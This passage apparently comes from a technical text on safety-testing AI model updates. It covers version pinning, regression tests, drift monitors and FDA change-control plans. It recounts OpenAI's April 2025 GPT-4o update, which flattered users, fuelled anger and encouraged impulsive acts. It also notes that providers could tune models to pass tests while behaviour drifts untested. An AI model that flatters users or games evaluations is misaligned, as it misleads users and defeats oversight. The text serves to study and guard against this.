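The shop can reduce the problem by asking for a fixed version of the model, an option that five of the nine providers document. This gives it time to test a new version before switching. However, providers eventually retire old versions, and the shop has to trust that the fixed version doesn't change. Replicate, a hosting company, lets customers check that today's model is identical to the one they tested, because it identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents.

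### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. A plant that reviewed several changes on separate forms could approve a dangerous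 combination in the same way.

| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests used for release decisions measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People may prefer a model that agrees with them |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the good results |

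The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The emergency prompt change was probably the right decision, but the US rule requires plants to review temporary changes of this kind.

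OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates. The company published this account less than a week after the rollback began, so it contains no evidence of whether the changes worked.

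A HAZOP row for MORE + agreement wouldn't have been enough to prevent this. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process had no test for flattery that could stop the launch.

### Retesting when the model behind an interface changes

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after each software change to check that nothing has broken. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, examined how this works when a supplier replaces the model behind an interface. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label comments as toxic or non-toxic, with four prompts and two collections of text. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave 10 updates and, across all prompts and collections, 80 comparisons.

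Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 cases. Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy rose, at least one correct answer nearly always became wrong. These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current ones, but the pattern still matters when a team designs its tests.

The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of one model, accuracy on internet comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. The shop therefore can't rely on another company's test of the new model, because that company uses a different prompt.

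The new errors were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of a collection of discussions between programmers but accounted for 90% of the new errors. Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices, or groups of similar cases, such as insults aimed at someone's code. A test that fails whenever a single answer changes would raise alarms constantly, while overall accuracy would hide a slice that had got much worse. A row in a HAZOP worksheet works well as a slice if it names a specific condition, such as dark clothing at dusk.

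### Linking each row to a test

A team can attach test cases and a limit to each row of the HAZOP worksheet, rerun the tests on every new version, and reopen any row that fails. Chishti and colleagues propose a scheme like this for companies that use someone else's model. The company writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by risk, and blocks an update that misses any limit. For an assistant that writes code, the limits might be a 95% pass rate on database code, perfect formatting of structured data, and no security violations.

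Researchers tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable while structured data often broke, a difference that an overall score could have hidden. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the prompts by guessing what might fail and set the limits by intuition.

The number of runs matters too. They ran each prompt three to five times. If a new version gets a prompt wrong 5% of the time, five runs will all succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Running many tests causes the opposite problem. If each of 60 rows has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one will fail about 45% of the time even when nothing has changed:

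$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

For rare failures, the cost can become impractical, because the team has to start counting clean encounters again for each version.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reruns all its tests every day, which also covers silent updates. When a test starts to fail, the system drafts a new prompt for a person to review. The new prompt could affect every reply, so it should go through all the tests, not only the one that failed.

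Tests tied to the rows of a HAZOP worksheet can't find a failure that the worksheet doesn't list. This matters more after an update, because the new version may fail in ways the old one never did. Some testing time should go to people who try the new version without a script, as OpenAI's expert testers did.

### Monitors that reopen a row

A team can also set a monitor to reopen a row when a measurement crosses a threshold. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that monitors of errors and response times won't detect a change in behaviour. In its example, a travel assistant stops putting non-stop flights first after an update, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern because the software never reports an error.

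*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between versions. Let *g*(*x*) be the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The measure is the share of requests for which the type changes:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

The shop can calculate *D* from ordinary requests without knowing the right outcome for each one. If the assistant used to pass complaints about burns to staff and now answers them itself, *D* goes up and someone can look at those requests. But if it used to tell customers to recycle a swollen battery and now tells them to post it, both replies count as answers and *D* stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately.

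Monitors are slow to detect rare failures. Suppose the shop gets 20 questions a week about batteries, and an update raises the share of replies without the safety warning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The first bad reply would come after five weeks on average, and someone would still have to notice it. Claude Code had far more users than the shop, yet Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, partly because the three changes affected different users at different times.

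An update can also make the monitor unreliable. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with a record of approved behaviour. A new model may reason differently while doing the same job, which would make the comparison meaningless. The paper proposes suspending the agent at once and building a new record before the agent resumes work. This is sensible for an agent that can move money, but it only works if somebody knows that the model has changed.

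The letter "x" test could provide that warning for about 14 cents a year per model. It works only where the supplier returns token probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues found for 23% of the hosted models they could reach. It also doesn't show what changed, so each alert would reopen every row for the model.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in abilities or refusals, updated documents after a smaller drift in behaviour, and disclosure after a new prompt, filter or tool is added. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers could tune a model to the tests while its behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover.

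### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI get approval for some future changes in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025), a plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes in the plan without a new application for each. However, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new application.

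A plan for SMIRK might allow its developers to retrain the network on new images, with the same inputs and outputs, if the retrained network meets every limit in the worksheet and has a negative flip rate below 0.5% for pedestrians in the car's path. The developers would have to reopen the study for any other change, such as extending SMIRK's use to dusk.

The main advantage is that people set the limits before they see the results. OpenAI made its decision when the user trial already looked good and the only evidence against the update was a few testers' impressions.

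A plan covers only changes that the maker controls and has thought of, so it wouldn't help the shop with a silent update or a new kind of battery. It also restricts changes to the network more tightly than the network's later behaviour, so retraining on approved images can still produce a failure that none of the agreed tests covers. GPT-4o might well have passed a plan with only numerical limits, so a plan should also give named testers the authority to stop a release because something seems wrong, even if they can't yet say what.
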